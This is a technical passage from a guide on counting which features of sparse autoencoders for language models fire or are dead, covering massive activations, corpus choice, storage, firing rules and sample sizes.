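| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start token added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Dropping the first token's activation is enough to remove the outliers in GPT-2, and in Llama if the text begins with a start token. Without one, Llama's outliers also appear at later positions. When training Llama Scope, He and colleagues put the start token in front of every document and discarded its activation. Doing the same is the safe way to collect data for Llama Scope.

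In the Gemma row, excluding position zero does little to remove outliers, while excluding special tokens helps a lot. This is probably because left padding moves the start token away from position zero in short sequences. Excluding tokens by identity is therefore safer than excluding them by position. Neither exclusion works for Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B, because other tokens in those models also have outlier activations, which only a filter on the vector's norm would remove.

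These tokens affect the live set because SAEs trained on them devote features to them. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that about 63 of the 64 active features on a massive-activation token were at least slightly aligned with the first principal component. In its Llama-3.1-8B SAE, 62 such features fired almost exclusively at the start token. If one of them fires at every start token in a corpus of 128-token sequences, its firing rate is 1/128, or 0.8%, which exceeds most firing-rate floors. If an analyst leaves out start tokens, the same feature will appear dead or nearly dead.

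The choice to include such tokens depends on whether the SAE was trained on them. If it wasn't, they give the encoder vectors unlike any in its training data. The same paper reports on a GPT-2 SAE trained without the activations whose length exceeded ten times the median. On ordinary tokens, its FVU was 0.093, about the same as a standard SAE's 0.094. On all tokens, its FVU was 3.5, several times worse than predicting the average, while the standard SAE scored 0.004.

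The Qwen Team did not publish the cutoff for its length filter, but a guess is good enough for most purposes. On Qwen3-8B, cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length all removed the same 0.8% of activations at layers 7 and 18. That is about one token per 128-token sequence, which fits the Qwen Team's remark that the outliers occur most often at the first token. At layer 30, cutoffs of 5 and 10 times the median still removed 0.8%, but 20 removed nothing. Ten times the median therefore worked at all three layers, and measuring the share of activations removed is an easy way to check a cutoff.

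Chat data contain another kind of special token. For its SAEs on instruction-tuned Gemma, Gemma Scope leaves out the fixed text that opens the user's turn, because those tokens have much larger activations and are the same in every document.

Context length, the number of tokens the model reads as one sequence, affects firing in two ways. Short sequences contain a higher share of early positions. First tokens make up 1.6% of a corpus cut into 64-token sequences, the length used by Gao et al., but 0.1% of one cut into 1,024-token sequences. Longer sequences also give the model more preceding text to use. He et al. trained on documents of up to 1,024 tokens and then tested on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens each. The mean number of active features rose from 50 to 55, and the reconstruction error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data.

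That is a mild change on average, but surrounding text can alter which features fire. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the set of features active on a prompt before and after several kinds of edit. Adding context or wrapping the prompt in an outer instruction changed this set more than local edits did. Someone measuring the live set for a chat assistant should therefore run the text in the chat format, with the usual instructions around it.

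### Choosing the corpus

Three kinds of text are reasonable, depending on what is being measured. Text from the training distribution shows which features the SAE uses on data like its training data. Held-out text from the same distribution shows this without reusing the training tokens, and it is the usual choice. He and colleagues, for example, evaluate on 50 million such tokens. Text from a domain of interest, such as medical notes or Python code, shows which features are available for work on that domain.

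The training distribution is not always available. Llama Scope used SlimPajama, a public corpus, and kept the proportions of its parts. Gemma Scope drew on the same distribution as the pretraining text of Gemma 1, and Qwen-Scope used the Qwen Team's in-house data. Outsiders have to approximate the Gemma and Qwen data with public text, and a feature that never activates on that text may still be live on the original data.

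Language-specific features are the clearest case. *Qwen-Scope* describes one that fires strongly when a reply to an English prompt drifts into Chinese, and another associated with classical Chinese. Both could easily have no activations on a corpus of English encyclopaedia articles.

Rates on mixed text follow from rates on its parts. If a corpus has domains with token shares s_1, s_2, … and a feature fires at rates r_1, r_2, … in them, its overall firing rate is

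r = s_1 r_1 + s_2 r_2 + …

Suppose a feature fires on 1 in 500 tokens of Python and on nothing else. In a corpus that is 5% Python, its rate is 0.05 × 0.002, or 1 in 10,000. Doubling the corpus by adding only prose halves the rate, but the number of firings stays the same. Adding text can therefore push a feature below a minimum rate but not below a minimum count. If the analyst stores separate counts for each domain, they can calculate the rates for any other mixture of those domains without another run.

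There is little direct evidence on how much the live set changes with the corpus. Lieberum and colleagues tested their SAEs on parts of the Pile, a large mixed corpus. Replacing activations with reconstructions harmed the model's predictions least on a set of formulaic mathematics problems and most on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings. They suspect the Europarl result is due to the mostly English training text. These results show that a dictionary can work much better on one corpus than another, but they measure reconstruction, not how many features are live on mathematics and dead on Europarl.

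Counting activations on a different corpus cannot add a feature that the SAE never learned. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that SAEs trained on the Pile for the chat model Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat failed to give a sparse, interpretable reconstruction of the refusal direction, a direction in activation space tied to the model refusing a request. Training a new SAE on chat data fixed this. Running the old SAE on chat data would have given an accurate live set, but one that still lacked a good refusal feature.

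### Testing the match before counting

A run on one or two million tokens is enough to compare results with published figures before trusting any count. Gemma Scope's figures come from 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, with special tokens excluded from the averages. A later section covers how many tokens a reliable live set needs.

The mean number of active features, which papers call L0, is the easiest figure to check. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measured it for dozens of released SAEs on WikiText-103, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, in sequences of 128 tokens. The table sets some of its results beside the published values:

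| SAE | Features | Published L0 | Measured L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 16k | 70 | 76.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 16k | 82 | 81.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 9 | 128k | 75 | 88.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 21 | 128k | 109 | 110.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 6 | 32k | 50 | 31.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 128k | 50 | 35.1 |
| GPT-2, layer 8 | 32k | 32 | 32.0 |

The paper covers 24 SAEs from the original Gemma Scope release. The 16 in middle and late layers all came within 5% of the published value, even though the text and sequence length differed from the originals. The eight in early layers were 6% to 18% above it. A change of corpus or context might plausibly produce a difference of that size.

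He and colleagues set a threshold for the Llama Scope SAEs after training so that 50 features fire per token on average, but all six of their SAEs in the comparison measured between 29 and 35. Wikipedia text seems unlikely to explain a shortfall of 29% to 41%, given how well the Gemma SAEs did on it. The cause may be a scaling error, though this is only a guess. Their list of post-training adjustments includes the offsets but not the threshold, and if S is above 1, a threshold that hasn't been divided by S is too high and stops some features from firing. Because firing rates add up to L0, a live set counted with that set-up would be based on firing rates about a third too low on average.

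The L0 values in the GPT-2 row agree exactly because that SAE is a TopK SAE, which activates k features on almost any input, including vectors from the wrong layer. L0 therefore can't show whether the activations match a TopK SAE, and the test has to rely on reconstruction error instead.

Reconstruction error can mislead too. For the Qwen-Scope SAE with k = 50 at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found an FVU of 0.33 on filtered activations and 0.23 on unfiltered ones. The mismatched data gave the better score. Massive activations supply nearly all the variance in the unfiltered data, so an SAE can get a low FVU by reproducing them only roughly. Outside the first principal component, the FVU was 0.34 with the filter and 20.8 without it. At layer 7, using unfiltered activations pushed the ordinary FVU above 1, which made the error easy to notice. The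 analyst should therefore compute FVU after the exclusions, and preferably again with the first principal component removed.

Context length also changes FVU by changing the share of massive activations. For a released Pythia-160M SAE, FVU rose from 0.024 with 128-token sequences to 0.119 with 2,049-token ones. The error outside the first principal component fell slightly, from 0.194 to 0.178, so the SAE reconstructed ordinary content no worse on long sequences. FVU rose because the long sequences contained a smaller share of massive activations, which lower it.

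Papers also define normalized reconstruction error differently. He et al. divide the squared error by the squared length of x, whereas fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides it by the variance around the mean. If the activations have a large mean, dividing by squared length gives a lower error for the same reconstruction.

An analyst can also check the set-up against the published share of dead features. *Qwen-Scope* reports a negligible number of dead features in almost all its SAEs at the end of training. He et al. aimed for about 10% of features never firing in 100,000 tokens. An analyst who finds half of a Qwen-Scope dictionary silent on a large and varied corpus has reason to suspect the set-up before the SAE.

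Passing these tests makes a large mismatch unlikely, but frequent features dominate both averages, so an error that affects only rare features would barely change them.

### Storing counts, codes or activations

To identify only the live features, the program needs to save only the counts to disk. It encodes a batch, adds one to each feature's counter for every token on which the feature fires, adds the number of tokens in the batch to a running total, and discards the activations. With eight-byte integers, the counters take 131 kB for 16,384 features and about 8 MB for a million.

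The firing counters should be integers, because a bfloat16 counter that goes up by one at a time sticks at 256. The token total should come from the same loop as the counts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that its original code counted firings over 106,496 activations but divided by 100,000, which inflated every rate by 6.5%. In a TopK SAE with k = 64, this error is visible because the mean number of active features appears to be 68.

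Streaming has a drawback: any new question, such as a different firing rule or the active support of one feature, means running the language model again. Storing the activations avoids this but takes far more space. Ten million vectors of width 2,304, the width of Gemma 2 2B, at two bytes per number come to

10,000,000 × 2,304 × 2 bytes ≈ 46 GB

for one layer. Training sets are much larger. Lieberum and colleagues put eight billion tokens from one site of Gemma 2 9B at about 100 TiB, in four-byte numbers. They still found storage worthwhile, since keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost them at least ten times less than generating them once more.

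Storing the sparse code is a middle option. With 82 active features per token, four bytes for each feature's index and two for its value, ten million tokens take about 5 GB. The file records every active support and allows a stricter firing rule later, but not a looser one, because it omits the scores that the activation function set to zero. The codes must stay aligned with the text, because a shift of one token attaches each active support to the wrong words without changing any count or firing rate. In *How Small Can We Go?*, Yeung (2026) found that misaligning two copies of the data by one token reduced the correlation between a feature's code values in the two copies to between 0.15 and 0.38.

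Yeung's main subject is how far one can compress stored activations. In one test, Yeung passed compressed copies of GPT-2 activations through an unchanged TopK SAE and correlated each feature's code values with those from the four-byte originals. The table shows the share of features with a correlation above 0.9:

| Storage format | Bytes per token | Features above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (fp16) | 1,536 | 100% |
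| 8-bit, one scale per token | 772 | 100% |
| 4-bit, one scale per token | 388 | 36.7% |
| 4-bit, entries standardized and rotated first | 388 | 100% |
| 256 principal components | 512 | 37.2% |

The plain 4-bit format fails because a few entries of each vector are much larger than the rest. With one scale per token, most of the sixteen levels cover the range of those large entries, and the ordinary entries are rounded to the few levels left. Subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation before rounding fixes this without taking more space, and the rotation adds almost no further improvement. The plain format did even worse at layer 16 of Pythia-1.4B, with a mean correlation of 0.16.

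Two-byte storage therefore looks safe for counting firings, and standardized 4-bit storage would shrink the 46 GB to about 12 GB. Computing the activations in bfloat16 also did little harm, with a mean correlation of 0.998. Yeung also retrained SAEs on compressed data, and even those trained on fp16 data recovered only about 60% of the original features. That matters for training an SAE, but not for running a finished one.

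Yeung's percentages cover only features that fire on more than 0.1% of tokens, which make up about 40% of the dictionary. Even when the correlation is above 0.9, weak firings can appear or vanish. The features most likely to cross the threshold between dead and live are the rare ones excluded from that test. Before deleting the original data, researchers should therefore count firings from both versions on the same sample and compare which features are live in each.

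## Choosing the rule for when a feature counts as firing

The best default is the simplest rule, which counts a feature as firing when its code value is above zero after the SAE's own activation function. This rule labels a feature dead only if deleting it would leave every reconstruction unchanged. Stricter tests can be useful, but they label some features dead that still contribute to reconstructions. The default is harder to apply to BatchTopK SAEs because their training-time activation function can give the same token different codes in different batches.

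### Six rules applied to one input

Suppose one token gives five features the made-up pre-activations below. Each later row applies a different firing rule, with the threshold in brackets where it varies by feature.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.004 |
| Above zero | fires | fires | fires | fires | fires |
| Above a tolerance of 0.01 | fires | fires | fires | fires | silent |
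| Above the learned threshold | fires (0.5) | silent (1.1) | fires (0.4) | fires (0.2) | silent (0.3) |
| Among the top 2 | fires | fires | silent | silent | silent |
| Above 0.5 for every feature | fires | fires | fires | silent | silent |
| Above half the feature's own maximum | silent (3.0) | fires (0.5) | silent (1.0) | fires (0.2) | silent (0.005) |

Testing for scores above zero suits ReLU SAEs, where it is the same as the default. It catches every feature that contributes to the reconstruction, but it also counts the low-scoring false positives that ReLU lets through, and feature E may be one. Applying this test to the pre-activations of a JumpReLU or TopK SAE is a mistake because those SAEs set many positive scores to zero. The test works on their code values, where it picks out exactly the features above their learned thresholds or in the top k. Zhang and Wang also describe Gated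 SAEs, which select the active features separately from estimating their strengths. The test should use the final code value for these SAEs too.

A small tolerance excludes a ReLU SAE's weakest firings, including any caused by rounding. If the decoder directions have length one, deleting features whose codes never exceed a tolerance ε changes an input's reconstruction by at most ε times the number of those features that fire on it. The tolerance has to match the scale of the SAE's codes. If an SAE divides its inputs by 10 before encoding, its codes are also about 10 times smaller, so a tolerance of 0.01 is about 10 times as strict. In a JumpReLU SAE, a tolerance below the smallest learned threshold has no effect.

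JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature during training, so it is natural to count a feature as firing when it exceeds that threshold. Because thresholds differ between features, feature B does not fire even though it has the second-highest score in the table, while D fires at 0.3. If training sets a threshold too high, the feature misses weak but real instances of a concept, and if it sets one too low, the feature produces false positives.

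Counting a feature as firing when it is in the top k is natural for TopK SAEs, but the fixed k causes errors. A feature can be left out only because k others score higher, and on a token with little content, features with low scores are still counted. Bussmann and colleagues found that their BatchTopK SAE used very few features on the start token, where a TopK SAE would still use k.

No SAE type calls for the minimum strengths in the last two rows. Researchers add them to pick out strong firings.

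### Why BatchTopK firing depends on the batch

BatchTopK spends one budget on the whole batch, so every score competes with every other score in it, including those from unrelated tokens.

For example, with k = 2 and two tokens per batch, each batch has four places. Batch A contains tokens t and u, and batch B contains t and v.

| Token | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
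| u | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| v | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The four largest scores in batch A are 3.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6, so feature 3 fires on t. In batch B they are 3.0, 2.5, 2.0 and 1.2, so feature 3 does not fire on t or v. Someone who ran only batch B would call feature 3 dead, although its score on t is the same in both batches.

Real batches contain thousands of tokens, so the cut-off should vary little if the tokens are randomly mixed. Evaluation batches are often less mixed. A batch taken from one long document may have an unusual cut-off, as may a batch with many start tokens, which leave more places for the other tokens. The set of live features can then change with the batch size or the order of the documents.

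The single global threshold that Bussmann and colleagues use after training removes this dependence. In the example, the smallest code values in the two batches are 0.6 and 1.2, so the threshold is their average, 0.9. Feature 3 now fires on v and never on t, whatever else is in the batch. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) applies the same method to SAEs trained with k = 32 on batches of 4,096 tokens. The thresholds were 0.783–0.787 in one set of three training runs and 0.741–0.743 in another, so the estimate varied little between runs in the same set. These values apply only after scaling each activation vector to length √d, as in training.

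One threshold may still suit some features better than others. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) compares BatchTopK's threshold with those that JumpReLU SAEs learn for each feature. The BatchTopK threshold was much higher. As the number of active features per token rose, it fell, while the JumpReLU thresholds rose and spread further apart. The paper suggests that separate thresholds let JumpReLU get close to the right cut-off for each feature, while a BatchTopK SAE can admit too many firings for some features and too few for others. With a single threshold, a feature whose genuine instances all have low scores could look dead.

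### Calibrating a threshold for each feature

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, gives every feature of a trained BatchTopK SAE its own threshold. The purpose was to measure how often pairs of features fire together, which requires firing decisions that stay the same from batch to batch. The main SAEs have 20,480 features, with k = 64, and read layer 20 of GPT-2 large. The procedure has three steps:

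1. Run BatchTopK on 5 million tokens and record each feature's firing rate.
2. For each feature i, find the threshold θ_i for which the share of tokens with a pre-activation above θ_i comes closest to that rate.
3. Keep the thresholds fixed, and count feature i as firing on a token exactly when its pre-activation exceeds θ_i.

Levinson then counted firings on 35 million fresh tokens. The average feature fires on 1 in 320 tokens, which gives it about 15,600 firings in the calibration data. A feature that fires a hundredth as often has about 156, so its threshold depends on far fewer tokens.

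Levinson calls this an equal-error-rate criterion. If the two rules fire equally often, the threshold must add as many firings as it removes, but it can still add and remove a lot of them. In the example above, the two batches contain four token positions, and BatchTopK fires feature 3 on one of them, t in batch A. The feature's scores on the four positions are 0.6, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.1. A threshold of 0.9 matches the rate of one in four, but the feature now fires on v instead of t. The firing rate is unchanged and the active support is completely different. (The new support is arguably the better one, since v has the higher score.)

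Calibration therefore makes firing reproducible and roughly preserves each feature's rate, but not necessarily its active support. It also doesn't determine a unique threshold for features that never fire during calibration, which are the ones that matter most here. Such a feature has a rate of zero, and every threshold above its highest score matches that rate equally well, so whether it fires on later text depends on which of these thresholds the analyst picks. The global threshold avoids this problem and is therefore a better choice for these features. This problem could hardly have affected Levinson's results, because the baseline SAE had two dead features and the SAE trained with the paper's new method had none.

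### Pooled medians and other minimum strengths

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. To compare how common features are in SAEs of different sizes, they took the median of each SAE's positive code values, across all its features and about 90 million texts. They used this median as the threshold for every feature in that SAE, counting a feature as active on a text only if its code exceeded it.

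On N texts, a TopK SAE produces at most N × k positive codes, and at most half of them can exceed their median. With the median as the firing threshold, the average firing rate of the SAE's m features is therefore at most k/(2m). For the largest SAE, with k = 128, this limit is 1 in 2,048, compared with 1 in 1,024 if every positive code counts as firing.

Using the pooled median as the threshold removes a larger share of firings from some features than from others. Suppose the median is 0.08 and two features each fire on 1,000 of a million texts. The feature with codes between 0.15 and 0.30 keeps all its firings, while the one with codes between 0.02 and 0.06 loses them all and looks dead. Frequent features also supply most of the codes used to compute the median. If their codes grew stronger, the median would rise, and a weak, rare feature could lose its last firings even if its own codes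 stayed the same.

During training, Peng and colleagues call a feature dead if it has had no positive code in the last 512 batches, or about a million texts. When they look for broad features that contain narrower ones, they require a code above 0.05, and when they match features to labelled categories, they tune a threshold for each match. Their rule for dead features doesn't use the median, so a feature can be live under that rule and have a rate of zero under the pooled median.

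They also checked whether such features affect one of their main findings, that common features are more likely to have a close match in every larger SAE. For SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 features, they calculated the probability that a randomly chosen feature with these matches is more common than a randomly chosen one without them. It was between 0.80 and 0.92 for all features, and between 0.79 and 0.91 after they excluded those with a rate of zero, so the finding does not depend on the weak features.

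The minimum strength can also differ by feature. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026), which studies image models, counts a feature as firing when its code exceeds that feature's mean over the training data. If the mean includes zeros, it equals the feature's firing rate times its average positive code. The threshold is then 1% of the average positive code for a feature that fires on 1% of inputs, and 50% for one that fires on half of them. This rule mostly discards activations from dense features, whereas the pooled median discards them from weak ones.

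*ConceptGuard* (2025) uses SAE features to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It tries three kinds of threshold for each feature: a high quantile of its activations, their mean plus some number of standard deviations, and their maximum. These suit finding unusually strong firings but work badly for separating live from dead features. If the 99th percentile is taken over all tokens, it is zero for any feature that fires on fewer than 1% of them, so the quantile test only checks whether an activation is above zero. If the threshold is the maximum, no activation on the same data can exceed it, so every feature looks dead.

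Raising the threshold helps with interpretation. *Human-like Content Analysis for Generative AI with Language-Grounded Sparse Encoders* (2025) varied the threshold for features that detect visual patterns. At higher thresholds, features fired less often, but a larger share of the images that activated a feature matched its description. Requiring a minimum strength is therefore reasonable when choosing examples of what a feature represents, though it is a poor test of whether the feature is dead.

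### Decisions near the cut-off

However carefully an analyst chooses the rule, some scores will lie so close to the cut-off that a tiny change moves them across it. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measures how far a feature's score is from this point. Write p_j for the feature's pre-activation and c_k for the kth largest pre-activation on the input. In a TopK SAE, the margin of feature j is

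p_j − max(c_(k+1), 0) if the feature fires, and p_j − max(c_k, 0) if it does not

Barring ties, the margin is positive exactly when the feature fires. In a ReLU SAE the margin is p_j, and in a JumpReLU SAE it is p_j minus the learned threshold.

Li tested five pairs of public TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. Each pair covers two neighbouring layers, and each SAE has 32,768 features, of which 16 or 32 fire on each token. At 512 positions in held-out text, Li set the code of each feature that fired in the earlier layer to zero and ran the model on to the next layer. This changed which features fired there in 74% to 89% of cases. Reducing the code by a tenth changed which features fired in 19% to 25% of cases.

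These figures count any change in the selection, even one feature replacing another. If one of 16 features is replaced, the old and new sets still share 15 of the 17 features that appear in either. So the selection rarely stays exactly the same, but the changes may be small.

The selection changes this often because some features are always close to the cut-off. The nearest silent feature typically scored only 0.008 to 0.018 below the cut-off. When such a feature crosses it, the feature's code jumps from zero to roughly the cut-off value, which was 6% to 15% of the largest score on the token. The codes of features that entered or left the selection changed by a median of 5.7 to 10.1 times as much as their scores. When the selection changed, these features accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the squared change in the code.

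In a ReLU SAE, a feature's code rises from zero without a jump when the feature starts firing. In the ReLU pair that Li tested, zeroing a feature pushed at least one score across zero in 69% of cases, but the features that crossed accounted for only 5% of the squared change. A tolerance can remove borderline firings from a ReLU SAE because their codes are close to zero. It can't do so in a TopK or JumpReLU SAE, where a feature that barely fires already has a code near the cut-off.

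Borderline features also matter when researchers compare two SAEs. An attribution graph is a table of how strongly each feature in one layer affects each feature in the next. Li trained SAEs with different random seeds and tried to reconstruct one SAE's graph from the other's. The reconstruction captured 85% of the graph's squared size on the first SAE's active features when it used all of the second SAE's features, but only 47% when it used just the active ones. Adding back the tenth of the silent features nearest the cut-off recovered 73% of that drop, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11%. Many of the features that seemed to be missing from the second SAE were therefore just below its cut-off.

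Changes in wording can alter the active features much more. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared sentences such as "This is a shovel" with versions that add one to five adjectives before the noun. Typically, 20% to 60% of the features that fired on the bare noun no longer fired on it once adjectives were added. Some of these lost features had been active in earlier layers. For about 80% of that group, the score on the noun was between −θ and θ, where θ is the learned threshold in a JumpReLU SAE and 0.1 in other types. Bolik and colleagues conclude that these features had weakened rather than been actively suppressed. But the range extends down to −θ, which is well short of firing, so the 80% is not a count of near misses.

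If a feature fires only two or three times, always just above the cut-off, a small change in numerical precision could remove those firings and make the feature count as dead. A few borderline decisions don't affect whether a feature that fires thousands of times is live. Fragile labels can be identified by storing each feature's largest margin over the whole dataset, which takes one extra number per feature. This margin is positive if the feature fires at least once, and if it is close to zero on either side, the feature's label could easily change.

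### Testing how much the rule matters

The direct test is to recompute the active supports under a slightly looser and a slightly stricter rule. These are reasonable choices for each SAE type:

| SAE type | Looser rule | Default | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | score above a small negative number | code above zero | code above a small tolerance |
| JumpReLU | 0.9 × learned thresholds | learned thresholds | 1.1 × learned thresholds |
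| TopK | top 1.1 × k | top k | top 0.9 × k |
| BatchTopK | lowest cut-off in any batch | global threshold | highest cut-off in any batch |

The analyst should apply all three rules in the same run, because the loosest one needs scores that the SAE's activation function would set to zero. The Jaccard index, a standard measure of overlap that Bolik and colleagues also use, is the number of members two sets share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no members in common.

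Within each row, a feature that fires on a token under a stricter rule also fires on it under the looser ones. The Jaccard index is then the smaller count divided by the larger, so three counters per feature are enough. If a feature fires 260 times under the looser rule, 200 times under the default and 150 times under the stricter rule, the Jaccard index is 0.77 between the default and looser rules and 0.75 between the default and stricter rules. Rules that are not nested, such as a global threshold and Levinson's calibrated thresholds, need one more counter for the tokens on which the feature fires under both.

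The same calculation works for the live set, but a high overlap there can hide disagreement about which features are dead. Suppose an SAE with 16,384 features has 15,000 live ones under the default rule and 14,700 under the stricter rule. The live sets have an overlap of 0.98. The dead sets contain 1,384 and 1,684 features, and their overlap is only 0.82. The same 300 features account for both differences, so a report on dead features should give both overlaps. It should also list those 300 features separately, with their counts under each rule.

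## Choosing the sample size and the firing floor

Even with a well-chosen firing rule, a feature with a count of zero may never fire on that kind of text, or may fire too rarely to show up in the sample. A larger sample lowers the highest firing rate that could plausibly go undetected. Ten million tokens is a reasonable default for a dictionary of tens of thousands of features, provided the tokens come from many documents.

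### What zero firings show

Suppose a feature fires on a share p of all tokens (p is a firing rate here, not a pre-activation), and an analyst draws N tokens independently. Each token fails to fire the feature with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all N fail is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

The approximation is very close when p is small. Only the product pN matters, which is the expected number of firings:

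| Expected firings, pN | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.005% |

A feature that fires on average once per million tokens has a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of one million tokens, and about a 0.005% chance in a sample of ten million.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the firing rate of a silent feature. Setting e^(−pN) to 0.05 gives p = ln(20)/N, or about 3/N, so zero firings in ten million tokens give a 95% upper limit of about 3 in 10 million. A feature with a higher rate would stay silent in fewer than 5% of samples of that size. The probability that the feature's rate is below the limit need not be 95%, because it also depends on how common such rare features are in the dictionary.

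The limit applies to one feature at a time. If 1,000 features all had a rate of exactly 3/N, about 50 of them would be silent in the sample. For 95% confidence that no feature above the limit has been missed in a dictionary of n features, the limit must be ln(20n)/N. With 16,384 features that is 12.7/N, so achieving the same limit for the whole dictionary takes about four times as many tokens as for one feature.

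### Why the number of documents matters

Tokens from the same document are not independent draws. A feature for a rare surname may fire forty times in one article about a person with that name and not at all in the next thousand.

Suppose the documents are independent, and a feature fires c times on average in each document where it fires at all. A sample of N tokens contains pN firings on average, but they fall in only about pN/c documents. The chance of missing the feature is then about

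e^(−pN/c)

so N tokens are worth only N/c independent ones, and the upper limit on the rate becomes 3c/N. Take a feature that fires once per million tokens with c = 20. Ten million tokens now miss it 61% of the time instead of 0.005%.

The value of c is unknown for a feature that never fired. The analyst can use a value from rare features that did fire, or avoid the problem by counting documents instead of tokens. Zero firings in M documents give an upper limit of about 3/M on the share of documents in which the feature fires, whatever the value of c. At 1,000 tokens per document, ten million tokens make 10,000 documents, and the limit is about 3 documents in 10,000.

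Taking one short passage from each document covers more documents for the same number of tokens, but it misses features that need a lot of preceding text.

### How many live features look dead

For a whole dictionary, the expected number of live features that a sample misses is the sum of the individual chances:

e^(−p_1 N) + e^(−p_2 N) + … + e^(−p_n N)

where the sum leaves out features with a rate of zero. The true rates are unknown, so the analyst has to assume a spread. Here is a made-up one for 16,384 features, with the expected number still silent after samples of four sizes:

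| Firing rate | Features | 100,000 tokens | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2,000 | 736 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 905 | 368 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 10 million | 300 | 297 | 271 | 110 | 0 |
| never | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| All silent features | | 2,022 | 723 | 194 | 84 |
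| Of these, live | | 1,938 | 639 | 110 | 0 |

After one million tokens, 88% of the silent features are live, and after ten million, more than half are. Silent features make up only 4% and 1% of the dictionary at these sample sizes, so counting them as dead barely changes the size of the live set, but it makes the list of dead features unreliable.

The answer depends on the lowest firing rates assumed. Many researchers expect the rates to follow a power law, because concept frequencies in natural data tend to follow one. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) build artificial data on that assumption, with rates from 0.4 down to 0.0005. If a real SAE's features had those rates, every one would almost certainly fire at least once in 100,000 independent tokens. The table shows the very different result when the rates run down to 1 in 10 million.

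The counts themselves provide a check that needs no assumed spread. Let f_1 be the number of features that fired exactly once, f_2 the number that fired exactly twice, and so on. Doubling the sample should then reveal about

f_1 − f_2 + f_3 − f_4 + …

new features. (Ecologists use this formula to predict how many new species a second survey will find.) In the example, about 400 features would fire exactly once in the first million tokens, and the full sum predicts that a second million would bring about 260 features out of silence. If firings come in bursts, f_1 should count the features that fired in exactly one document.

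### Rare firing in real and artificial dictionaries

The largest scan with available dead-feature counts found almost no dead features. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 2,000 of the roughly 131,000 features in a BatchTopK SAE trained on layer 42 of Qwen3.6-27B. Only 2 never fired in 60.8 million tokens. The exact 95% interval for the share of silent features is 0.012% to 0.36%, or roughly 16 to 470 features in the whole dictionary. If the tokens were independent, the upper limit on either silent feature's firing rate would be about 1 in 20 million.

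Their main experiment shows that failing to fire on a handful of texts is weak evidence that a feature is dead, even when a model wrote those texts specifically to activate it. They trained a language model to write text that activates a given direction, and had it write eight texts for each of the 1,998 features that fired in the scan. For 231 of these features, none of the eight texts worked. Yet those 231 had fired a median of 2,760 times in the scan, or about 45 times per million tokens, and their strongest firings were typically 8.6 times the SAE's threshold.

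SAE features trained on artificial data can fire far more rarely than any concept in that data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated activation vectors from 16,384 known directions, trained SAEs with 4,096 features on them, and checked for dead features on one million samples. Dead features became more common when only 15 features fired per input, in BatchTopK SAEs and especially in Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own. Many of these features still fired occasionally, but much less often than once per window used to detect dead features.

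Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this happened because training had settled into a poor local minimum, a solution that small changes to the weights do not improve. Rare concepts cannot explain it. The rarest direction in the artificial data is active on about 1 sample in 2,000, so a feature that tracked it accurately would fire about 500 times in a million samples.

In a 2023 replication of Anthropic's early SAE work on a one-layer language model, the features' firing rates fell into two separate clusters. About 60% of the features were "ultra-low-frequency features", which fired on fewer than 1 token in 10,000. None was completely dead. Removing them all lowered the reconstruction score only from 92% to 91%, and they did not seem interpretable.

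The cluster's firing rates also changed during training. The training code reset any feature that fired on fewer than 1 token in 100,000, but after about 1.6 billion tokens the rates began to rise and passed that threshold, so the code stopped resetting those features. By two billion tokens, most of the cluster's features fired on between 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 10,000 tokens. A cut-off that separated the two clusters early in training would have put many of the same features on the other side later.

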